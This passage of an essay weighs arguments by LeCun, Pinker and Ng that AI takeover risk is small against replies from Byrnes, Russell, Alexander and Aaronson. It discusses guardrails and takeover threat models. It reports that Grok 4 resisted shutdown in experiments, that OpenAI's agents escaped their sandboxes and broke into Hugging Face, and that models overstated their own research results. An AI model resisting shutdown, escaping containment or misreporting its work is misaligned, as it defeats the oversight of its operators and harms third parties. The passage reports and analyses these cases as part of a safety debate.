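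LeCun told The Hub in 2023 that language models were "intrinsically unsafe", but he said in Seoul that developers can fine-tune them not to give dangerous answers. These remarks are hard to reconcile, though they may both be true, because a model that refuses to answer a dangerous question could still do damage when it works as an agent. In that case, fine-tuning offers much less reassurance than building a machine with guardrails would.

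### Would the guardrails hold?

A guardrail only helps if the system can predict that a plan would break it. In the kitchen example, suppose the world model wrongly puts the chance of hitting the child at 2% instead of 30%. The direct route now has a penalty of 12, less than the 14 for the safe one, so the robot takes the direct route toward the child, even though the guardrail is exactly as the engineers wrote it.

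Better predictions would help with that mistake. But in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that accurate prediction is not enough to make a system safe. Errors can also enter through what the system observes and remembers, how it scores outcomes, and how it carries out its plan.

The weights are another weak point. In LeCun's 2022 design, the terms of the intrinsic cost are fixed, but the configurator can adjust how much each one counts. If it cut the cost of hitting a person from 100 to 10, the direct route would have a total cost of 13 and the system would choose it again. Designers could lock the weight, or make the system reject any plan with more than a tiny chance of a collision. But they would have to add that rule to the 2022 design, and it would still depend on the world model's prediction.

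Planning is also slow, so LeCun has the machine train a quick policy to imitate its plans, much as a learner driver's deliberate movements become habits. When the machine acts from habit, it doesn't use the world model or the cost module, so the guardrail that influenced the habit no longer checks each action. That may be fine in a familiar kitchen but dangerous in a situation unlike those in which the machine practised.

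It is also difficult to specify what the guardrail should forbid. An engineer can easily set a fixed limit on the force in a robot's arm because a sensor measures force, but no sensor measures harm, consent or whether people remain in control. The machine has to learn these concepts from data, and the guardrail has to refer to whatever the machine has learned. In the discussion below his essay on LeCun's paper, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes asked how this could work when the learned concepts keep changing and the intrinsic cost must not. If designers freeze the concepts, they will fit new situations badly, but if the concepts keep developing, the guardrail's meaning may change even though nobody has touched its code.

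In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would make a machine care about people. LeCun's paper offers only a few phrases, such as finding human praise rewarding and human pain unpleasant. Byrnes guesses at how this might be done: people rate video clips for signs of human happiness, a network learns to predict the ratings, and engineers freeze the network and use it as part of the intrinsic cost. A machine with this cost could score very well by keeping people drugged and grateful.

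Testing may not catch such cases, because the actor searches for whatever plan scores best and so, in effect, also searches for mistakes in the scoring. A stronger planner evaluates more unusual plans and is more likely to find one that the designers never imagined.

Byrnes also notes that LeCun proposes to give machines something like hunger, pain and curiosity. This is awkward for LeCun because he argues elsewhere that machines will lack troublesome drives unless people build them in. A robot that finds a low battery unpleasant has a direct reason to protect its power supply. Designers could leave out hunger, but Byrnes suspects that a machine of this kind needs curiosity to learn.

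He does see an advantage in the design, which keeps the machine's goals and its knowledge of the world in separate parts, so engineers know where to look for each. He guesses that the human brain's version of the intrinsic cost would fit into a few hundred or a few thousand lines of code, though nobody knows what those lines are. He objects that LeCun has not specified the intrinsic cost, which he considers the hardest part.

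Researchers have begun to test the basic idea on language-model agents. In *SafePred* (2026), a model predicts the consequences of an agent's actions on a computer before the agent carries them out. This made agents safer with predictors of several sizes, but the failures showed that such a guardrail depends on the quality of its reasoning and of the safety policy that people give it. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that relying more heavily on predictions did not steadily improve safety. The benefit varied between models and settings, and the checks used much more computing and sometimes stopped agents from finishing their tasks. Both studies are evidence that prediction does not make safety easy, but neither tested LeCun's full design, which he might still make work.

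Nobody knows yet whether LeCun could do this. In 2023 he told The Hub that he had a potential solution "which we haven't built", and so didn't know whether it worked. His company, AMI Labs, is now building world models for industry (Constantin, 2026, *'I think he's completely deluded'*). The leading AI products are still built around language models, which LeCun considers the wrong foundation. Even if his design is as safe as he hopes, that is no reassurance about the systems companies are deploying now.

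LeCun and Bengio also disagree about whether advanced AI should have goals. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to develop what he calls Scientist AI, which would explain and predict the world without trying to achieve anything in it. LeCun wants objectives to drive everything a machine does, and expects people to set them. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that even if AI systems become better than people at research, "we will still be their boss".

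A system without goals has no reason to resist shutdown, so Bengio's approach blocks the takeover argument at an earlier step. But people want AI that does things, and anyone could turn a good predictor into an agent by asking it which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying out that action. Bengio hopes Scientist AI could block dangerous actions by other agents. To do that, it would have to predict consequences and recognise harm, so it would face much the same difficulty as LeCun's guardrails.

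### Pinker's contradiction argument

Pinker thinks that the fear of an AI causing disaster by misunderstanding an instruction refutes itself. In the standard examples, someone tells an AI to maintain the water level behind a dam and it floods a town, or tells it to make paper clips and it turns everyone into paper clips. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker replies that such stories rest on two unlikely assumptions. The first is that humans would be brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. The second is that the AI would be brilliant enough to rewire brains but too foolish to see what people meant. He argues that weighing conflicting goals and interpreting what a speaker intends are part of intelligence, not extras that engineers might forget to install.

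This works well against a machine that floods the town by mistake, but not against one that knows the operators would be horrified and has an objective that counts only the water level. A tax lawyer may understand exactly what the legislators intended and still look for a loophole. Pinker supplies the premise for this reply in the same essay, when he writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". If so, a machine could understand what people want without wanting it too.

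He could reply that developers train today's assistants to act on what users mean, so understanding and motivation may develop together. Language models handle most vague requests sensibly, which gives this reply some support. But the reply depends on how well training works, and there is no contradiction in supposing that training might fail. In the shutdown experiments, Grok 4 usually kept resisting even after researchers gave it a clear instruction to comply.

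Pinker's point about testing has a better historical basis. He notes that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% from their peaks, as governments and engineers used accident statistics to make technology safer. He complains that people who fear AI write as if none of this had happened. This record is a good reason to expect engineers to correct ordinary AI failures. But the lessons came from accidents that had already killed people, so the record is weaker evidence that engineers can prevent a failure that must not happen even once.

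In *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, the philosopher Émile Torres, then writing as Phil Torres, attacked at length the chapter of *Enlightenment Now* that contains these arguments. Torres accused Pinker of attacking weak versions of his opponents' views, including those on superintelligence, and of largely ignoring the scholarly literature. Torres also checked Pinker's sources, including Eric Zencey, whom Pinker had quoted on the seductions of apocalyptic thinking. Zencey told Torres that the quotation was accurate but "taken completely out of context", and that he does take the threat of ecological catastrophe seriously.

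Pinker considers the AI threat a 21st-century version of the Y2K bug, a fault in how old software stored dates that people feared would cause chaos on 1 January 2000. He means that it is a panic about very little. Torres found that the New York Times article and video Pinker cited were more balanced than his account. The video mentions a US Senate report which concluded that government and industry had averted a crisis, at a cost of about $100 billion, although they may have overspent by 30%. Pinker's best evidence is that many countries and small businesses did nothing and had no trouble. If the Senate report is right, though, engineers prevented a Y2K disaster because people worried about it in time.

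The mathematician Olle Häggström (2019) called Torres's rebuttal "crushing". *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, describes a shorter version in Salon as "pugnacious" and includes Pinker's reply. Careless sourcing would make the chapter a less trustworthy guide to the field, but it wouldn't make the contradiction argument wrong.

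### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents was an unplanned test of how well a leading company contains its systems. LeCun says the agents only did as asked, and he blames their leaky sandboxes. He told Forlini that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, also held OpenAI's management responsible.

An OpenAI safety researcher agreed with LeCun that the labs' security is weak, but named it as one of the main reasons why AI may do "great harm to the world". LeCun thinks competent people can fix the problem, while the researcher thinks companies are building more and more capable agents without the competence to contain them.

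LeCun also concedes more than he seems to intend when he defends the agents. Russell's coffee robot does what people ask too. The worry was always that a capable system might pursue an assigned task by means nobody wanted. An agent that breaks into another company while doing its job fits that description rather well, and it can do so without wanting to dominate anyone.

The break-in counts against an assumption that LeCun and Pinker share, that capable engineers can be relied on to take obvious precautions. In 2023 LeCun's case for gradual development depended on keeping early systems in a sandbox, and three years later OpenAI, one of the world's leading AI companies, failed to keep its agents in one. The break-in is not evidence that the agents wanted power for its own sake, or that they would have fought an attempt to shut them down. It also does not test objective-driven AI, since OpenAI's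 agents run on language models.

He could fairly reply that this is how gradual development is supposed to work. A limited system caused limited damage, people noticed, and engineers can now build better sandboxes. If more capable agents stay inside them, that will be good evidence for his view. But agents from Anthropic and Meta also intruded on outside systems in 2026. The comparison with jet engines only works if companies learn from small accidents faster than their systems become capable of causing large ones.

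## Ng and Pinker: the danger is too distant, and intelligence has limits

Ng's Mars comparison and Pinker's doubts about superintelligence rest on claims about what AI can do, not on what goals machines would have or how well engineers could restrain them. The progress of the past decade is therefore a fair test of both arguments.

### Overpopulation on Mars

In *The case against killer robots*, a February 2015 Splinter interview, Ng imagined a Mars colony, hundreds of years from now, where people were dying of pollution. If someone asked how he could not care about them, he would answer that "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He allowed that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but for now he was more worried about jobs.

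He repeated the comparison often, with small changes. *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* (Montgomery, 2023) quotes another version from 2015, in which he distinguished intelligence from sentience but still accepted that a race of killer robots was possible in the far future. According to *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016), he told a conference in March 2016 that worrying about killer robots "today" was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and again granted that the danger might come some day. *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) quotes a version that ends with "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out". Promising that there will be time later is a bolder claim than saying that work on the problem would be useless now.

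Russell replied in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that Ng's comparison was wrong. Companies and governments were already spending heavily on making AI more capable, which Russell thought was more like preparing to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there.

Early safety work also turned out to be productive, though Ng had said in 2015 that it wouldn't be. In 2017 Christiano and other researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, which showed how to train a system on people's judgements of its behaviour when nobody could write down the goal. OpenAI later used a version of this method to turn its language models into ChatGPT. The method was useful work on alignment, though it hasn't solved the problem.

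His forecast has changed too. In 2015 he argued that human-level AI would need very different algorithms, because translation programs were trained on far more text than any person could read and still translated worse. He was right that new ideas were needed, but an important one, the transformer design behind today's language models, arrived in 2017. In Stanford News' *Stanford's Robot Makers*, from January 2019, he still thought that general intelligence might be hundreds or thousands of years away. By March 2026 he was saying decades, according to the headline of QOSHE's *Andrew Ng Says AGI Is Decades Away* (2026). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most mental work.) The shorter forecast weakens the Mars comparison, because people routinely plan decades ahead for pensions and power stations.

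### Where one in 10 million comes from

By December 2023 Ng was arguing that the danger was tiny as well as distant. In his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he said he saw no plausible path to human extinction, and he illustrated the point with a calculation for the next 100 years:

1. A leading AI system goes rogue and adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 0.1%.
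2. Other leading systems fail to notice and stop it: less than 1%.
3. It gains the means to kill everyone, perhaps by getting hold of nuclear weapons: less than 1%.

Multiplying these gives one in 10 million. At that rate, he added, one would expect AI to cause human extinction about once in a billion years.

News stories often repeat the result as Ng's estimate, but he called the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable. He did believe that the risk was "vanishingly small". The three inputs are his own judgements, and he gave a short reason for each: today's systems know that people want them to obey the law and avoid harm, companies and universities are getting better at spotting AI risks, and nuclear weapons have safeguards.

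The method is sensible, since anyone who disagrees can see which number to dispute. But the answer depends heavily on the inputs. Someone who put each step at 10% would get one in 1,000. The second step depends on the other systems being reliable guards, although systems trained in similar ways may share the same faults. The calculation also covers only extinction, so a takeover that left people alive but powerless wouldn't count.

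A more general problem with such a small estimate is that the analysis behind it could be wrong. Suppose Ng is 99% sure of his analysis, and that if he has made a mistake the true risk is 1%. The overall risk is then at least 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, which is a thousand times his figure of one in 10 million. To defend his figure, he would have to be almost certain that he hadn't overlooked anything, and three rough guesses can't justify that much confidence.

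Ng complained that most arguments for extinction amount to "it could happen", and that he couldn't disprove them, just as he couldn't prove that radio signals from Earth won't bring hostile aliens. That is a reasonable objection to a bare possibility, but the takeover argument also gives a reason why many different goals would lead a machine to resist control.

### Do the warnings serve the people who make them?

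In his Senate statement, Ng also suggested why people would exaggerate the danger. He accepted that some are sincere, but said that large companies would like licensing and reporting rules that "pull up the ladder" and keep out new competitors. He added that non-profits raise money to fight the "phantoms" they conjure up, and that individuals gain visibility and speaking fees.

The charge against companies is economically plausible. If complying with a safety law costs $10 million, a company with billions in revenue will hardly notice, but a start-up may have to close. A group that gives its model away has no revenue to pay for compliance. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage.

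Ng repeated the charge in September 2026, after Coxon's resignation. He told Bloomberg TV that extinction warnings were "much more science fiction than science" and that the industry was again stoking fear to win publicity and shape regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, put the chance of an AI doomsday at 0% and accused AI leaders of having "ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*). Constantin adds that The Next Web's reporting found people imitating one another's posts after the resignation but found no coordinated campaign.

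Hinton answered Ng on X in October 2023, writing that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat, and that this didn't fit the idea of a big-tech conspiracy. Alexander makes a similar point about the executives. In 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and before he worked in technology, Amodei was debating how superintelligence might destroy humanity. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he was talking about getting AI developers to cooperate on safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 to warn about AI, risked losing $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company.

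This is good evidence that many of the warnings are sincere. It doesn't rule out regulatory capture, because a company can sincerely fear AI and still lobby for the version of a safety law that suits it best. Alexander goes too far when he calls all the stories about corporate motives "clearly false".

But if Ng is right, and a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, then the warning isn't evidence of either danger or safety. It also doesn't affect arguments and experiments that outsiders can check. Ng invests in companies that build on AI and Huang sells AI chips, so anyone who discounts testimony because of self-interest should discount their reassurances too.

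### Pinker: intelligence is a set of mechanisms

Pinker's objection does not depend on the industry's motives. In the debate that Aaronson (2022) published as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Pinker defined intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". A basketball move that is smart for a team trying to win is stupid for one trying to lose, and a move may be smart under professional rules but not under college rules. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He therefore expected "better and better gadgets", each built for its job, and no all-powerful general intelligence.

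Aaronson admitted he couldn't define superintelligence, but thought he could describe something that would qualify. He imagined an AI that thinks exactly as Albert Einstein would, but a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. He then added equally fast versions of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker, each able to work with thousands of copies of itself. If a brain is a kind of computer, nothing in physics seems to forbid this.

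Pinker answered that Einstein was brilliant at some things and unimpressive at others, including politics, so a faster Einstein would also produce bad ideas faster. He also argued that speed helps little when the number of possible theories grows exponentially. If each extra bit of complexity doubles that number, a blind search that runs a thousand times faster gets through theories only about ten bits longer, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. And however quickly scientists think, he said, they have to wait for particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials.

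Aaronson replied that the second answer changed his example, in which the AI was already as good as Einstein at finding the few promising theories before he sped it up. He seems right. In the comments, the computer scientist Ernest Davis offered a better version of Pinker's objection, that speeding up a mediocre physicist of 1910 would probably produce thousands of mediocre papers. So speed is valuable only if the thinker is good to begin with, as Einstein was.

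Pinker's strongest point is the one about experiments. If a research project spends half its time waiting for experiments, thinking a thousand times faster only doubles its speed, and if it spends a tenth of its time waiting, the project runs about ten times as fast. But existing data may hold a lot of undiscovered knowledge. Another commenter, Mateus Araújo, argued that the physics behind special relativity was in place by 1862, so a fast enough Einstein could have found it 43 years earlier.

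In a second exchange, recorded in Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, arguing that engineers build machines that fly and machines that see X-rays without discovering a single thing called "superpower". Aaronson answered that someone in the 19th century could have said much the same about a device that plays music, sends letters and does sums. He also pointed out that the width of the birth canal and the body's energy supply limited the human brain, so there is little reason to think the brain is close to the best physics allows.

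Pinker also asked why anyone would build a general system when a specialised one would do each job better. Specialised AI still drives cars and predicts the shapes of proteins, but since 2022 the leading AI companies have sold general models that translate, write programs and draft contracts, because one expensive model can serve millions of customers with different needs.

### The 2026 exchange with Scott Alexander

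The argument resumed on 20 September 2026, when Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling formal debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", and set out four arguments. In the first, he restated his account of intelligence and objected to extrapolating from animals to people and then to an all-knowing machine.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied that his argument did not depend on so strong a claim. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that the series will at some point pass humans. He agreed that progress will level off eventually, but saw no good reason to expect that to happen just below human level.

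He also drew on psychology, Pinker's own field, to argue against him. Pinker accepts that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that psychologists summarise with a number called *g*. Researchers have found similar patterns in rats and primates. Alexander says that AI models show a similar pattern too. The models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, he says, often without special training in those skills.

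Pinker had anticipated this in 2022. He compared *g* to a consumer magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with better engines may also have better sound systems, but the rating doesn't explain how an engine works, and nobody can design a "supervehicle" by extrapolating it.

Alexander and Pinker each have a point. A car buyer who has seen every new model beat the last one on nearly every test can reasonably expect the next to be better, without understanding engines. That is enough for Alexander's forecast. The takeover argument requires only a machine that is better than people at the things that win conflicts, such as planning, persuasion and engineering, not an all-knowing one. But the car's rating doesn't show that it can cross a river, and Pinker could fairly say that rising scores on translation and mathematics don't show whether a machine could outmanoeuvre a whole society trying to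 stop it. Hollis Robbins makes the same objection, "Smarter at what?", in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), a satirical review that awards Pinker the point on intelligence.

Pinker returned to the subject on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). He attacked *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and noted that Alexander has put the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three. Robbins quotes Pinker calling such figures "moods with decimal points". The phrase is a good description of any number with no model behind it, including Ng's one in 10 million. If nobody can calculate the risk, confident reassurance also deserves distrust.

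### How the predictions turned out

All three men have made forecasts specific enough to check. The list below isn't a random sample, because Alexander chose two of Pinker's forecasts and critics tend to remember the ones that failed.

| Date | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2015, 2019 | Ng: dangerous or general AI may be hundreds or thousands of years away | Still open, but by 2026 Ng said decades |
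| January 2022 | LeCun: text will never teach a language model that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Chatbots could answer such questions by 2023 |
| June 2022 | Pinker: doubts that each bigger GPT will avoid the last one's silly mistakes | Later models got the examples right |
| July 2022 | Pinker: AI is years, if not decades, from driving better than people | Within about three years, Waymo's driverless taxis had fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the cities they served |
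| February 2023 | Pinker: doubts that ChatGPT will improve exponentially | The length of software task that AI could finish doubled about every seven months, by a 2025 estimate from the evaluation group METR |

Pinker's forecast about driving was the best of these, since "years" was correct. His worst misjudgement was about the present. In June 2022 he wrote that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief, except to show how well it could fake one, because such programs have no way to represent what a person intends. ChatGPT came out five months later and people used it for both, though not always successfully. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers over a brief citing nonexistent cases that ChatGPT had made up.

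In talks in 2023, LeCun also gave a mathematical argument that language models would fail. He supposed that each word has a small chance *e* of taking the answer permanently off course, so an answer of *n* words is right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 0.1%, a 1,000-word answer has a 37% chance of being right, and a 10,000-word answer has almost none. The formula is correct, but it assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. If the model catches and fixes 99% of its errors, the chance for 10,000 words rises to about 90%. Models now check their work and run their own code, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day.

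Training bigger models on more text was not enough to achieve all this. Companies also trained them on problems with checkable answers, gave them time to reason before replying, and added tools such as web search. That supports LeCun and Pinker's view that language models lacked something important. But engineers added what was missing to the language models and didn't have to start again, so LeCun's description of them as an "off-ramp" looks less convincing than it did.

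### More capable, but able to take over?

In 2022 Aaronson gave "prove the Riemann hypothesis" as an example of a narrow goal that a future AI might pursue better than any human. This 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed was then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Mathematicians using AI proved it in November 2026. Alexander reports that an internal OpenAI model had already solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

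Progress in practical work has been nearly as fast. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Anyone who expected such systems to be centuries away was wrong, although Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional standard on more than half the projects.

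AI has done less well at research that depends on choosing good experiments. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, even though they had already been exposed to the method. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues found that agents could do all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the questions' original authors rejected both results.

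This pattern fits Pinker's account fairly well. Mathematicians can check a proof by computer without waiting for a laboratory, and programmers can test code in seconds. Progress has been fastest where feedback is quick and easy to get, and slower where someone has to judge which experiment is worth running. But these are small studies of models that are improving quickly, so they are better evidence about models in 2026 than about any lasting limit.

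Even an AI that did all of this better than people wouldn't necessarily be able to overpower them. It would also need money, equipment and a way to keep running while people tried to shut it down. Ng likewise argued in his Senate statement that ChatGPT can tell you how to win an Olympic medal, but winning one is still very hard, and so is the laboratory work behind a biological weapon. He also expected an early warning, because drug companies should be able to produce cheap new cures before a terrorist could produce a plague.

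His argument is weaker for attacks that need no laboratory. Software gives an attacker quick feedback, and OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July 2026. An AI could also pay or persuade people to do physical work for it. But it would have to do this on a large scale without anyone stopping it, and high scores in mathematics or freelance work are weak evidence that it could.

Aaronson shows that someone can believe superintelligence is possible without being convinced that it will kill everyone. He argued for its possibility in 2022, but *Why am I not terrified of AI?* explains why he was "still not fully on board" with the standard story of how AI would do so. He has since moved towards the pessimists. In a post on Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he wrote that he had failed to see as far ahead as they had and that the least he could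 do was update his views.

In his 2022 exchange with Pinker, he had also described how people could lose control without a fight. He imagined AI systems that pursue only narrow goals but do every job better than people, leaving humanity in something like "a giant AI-run preschool or retirement home". The limits Pinker sees in intelligence wouldn't prevent this, since gadgets that were each good at one job could together produce it. It would become a takeover if people later wanted control back and couldn't get it.
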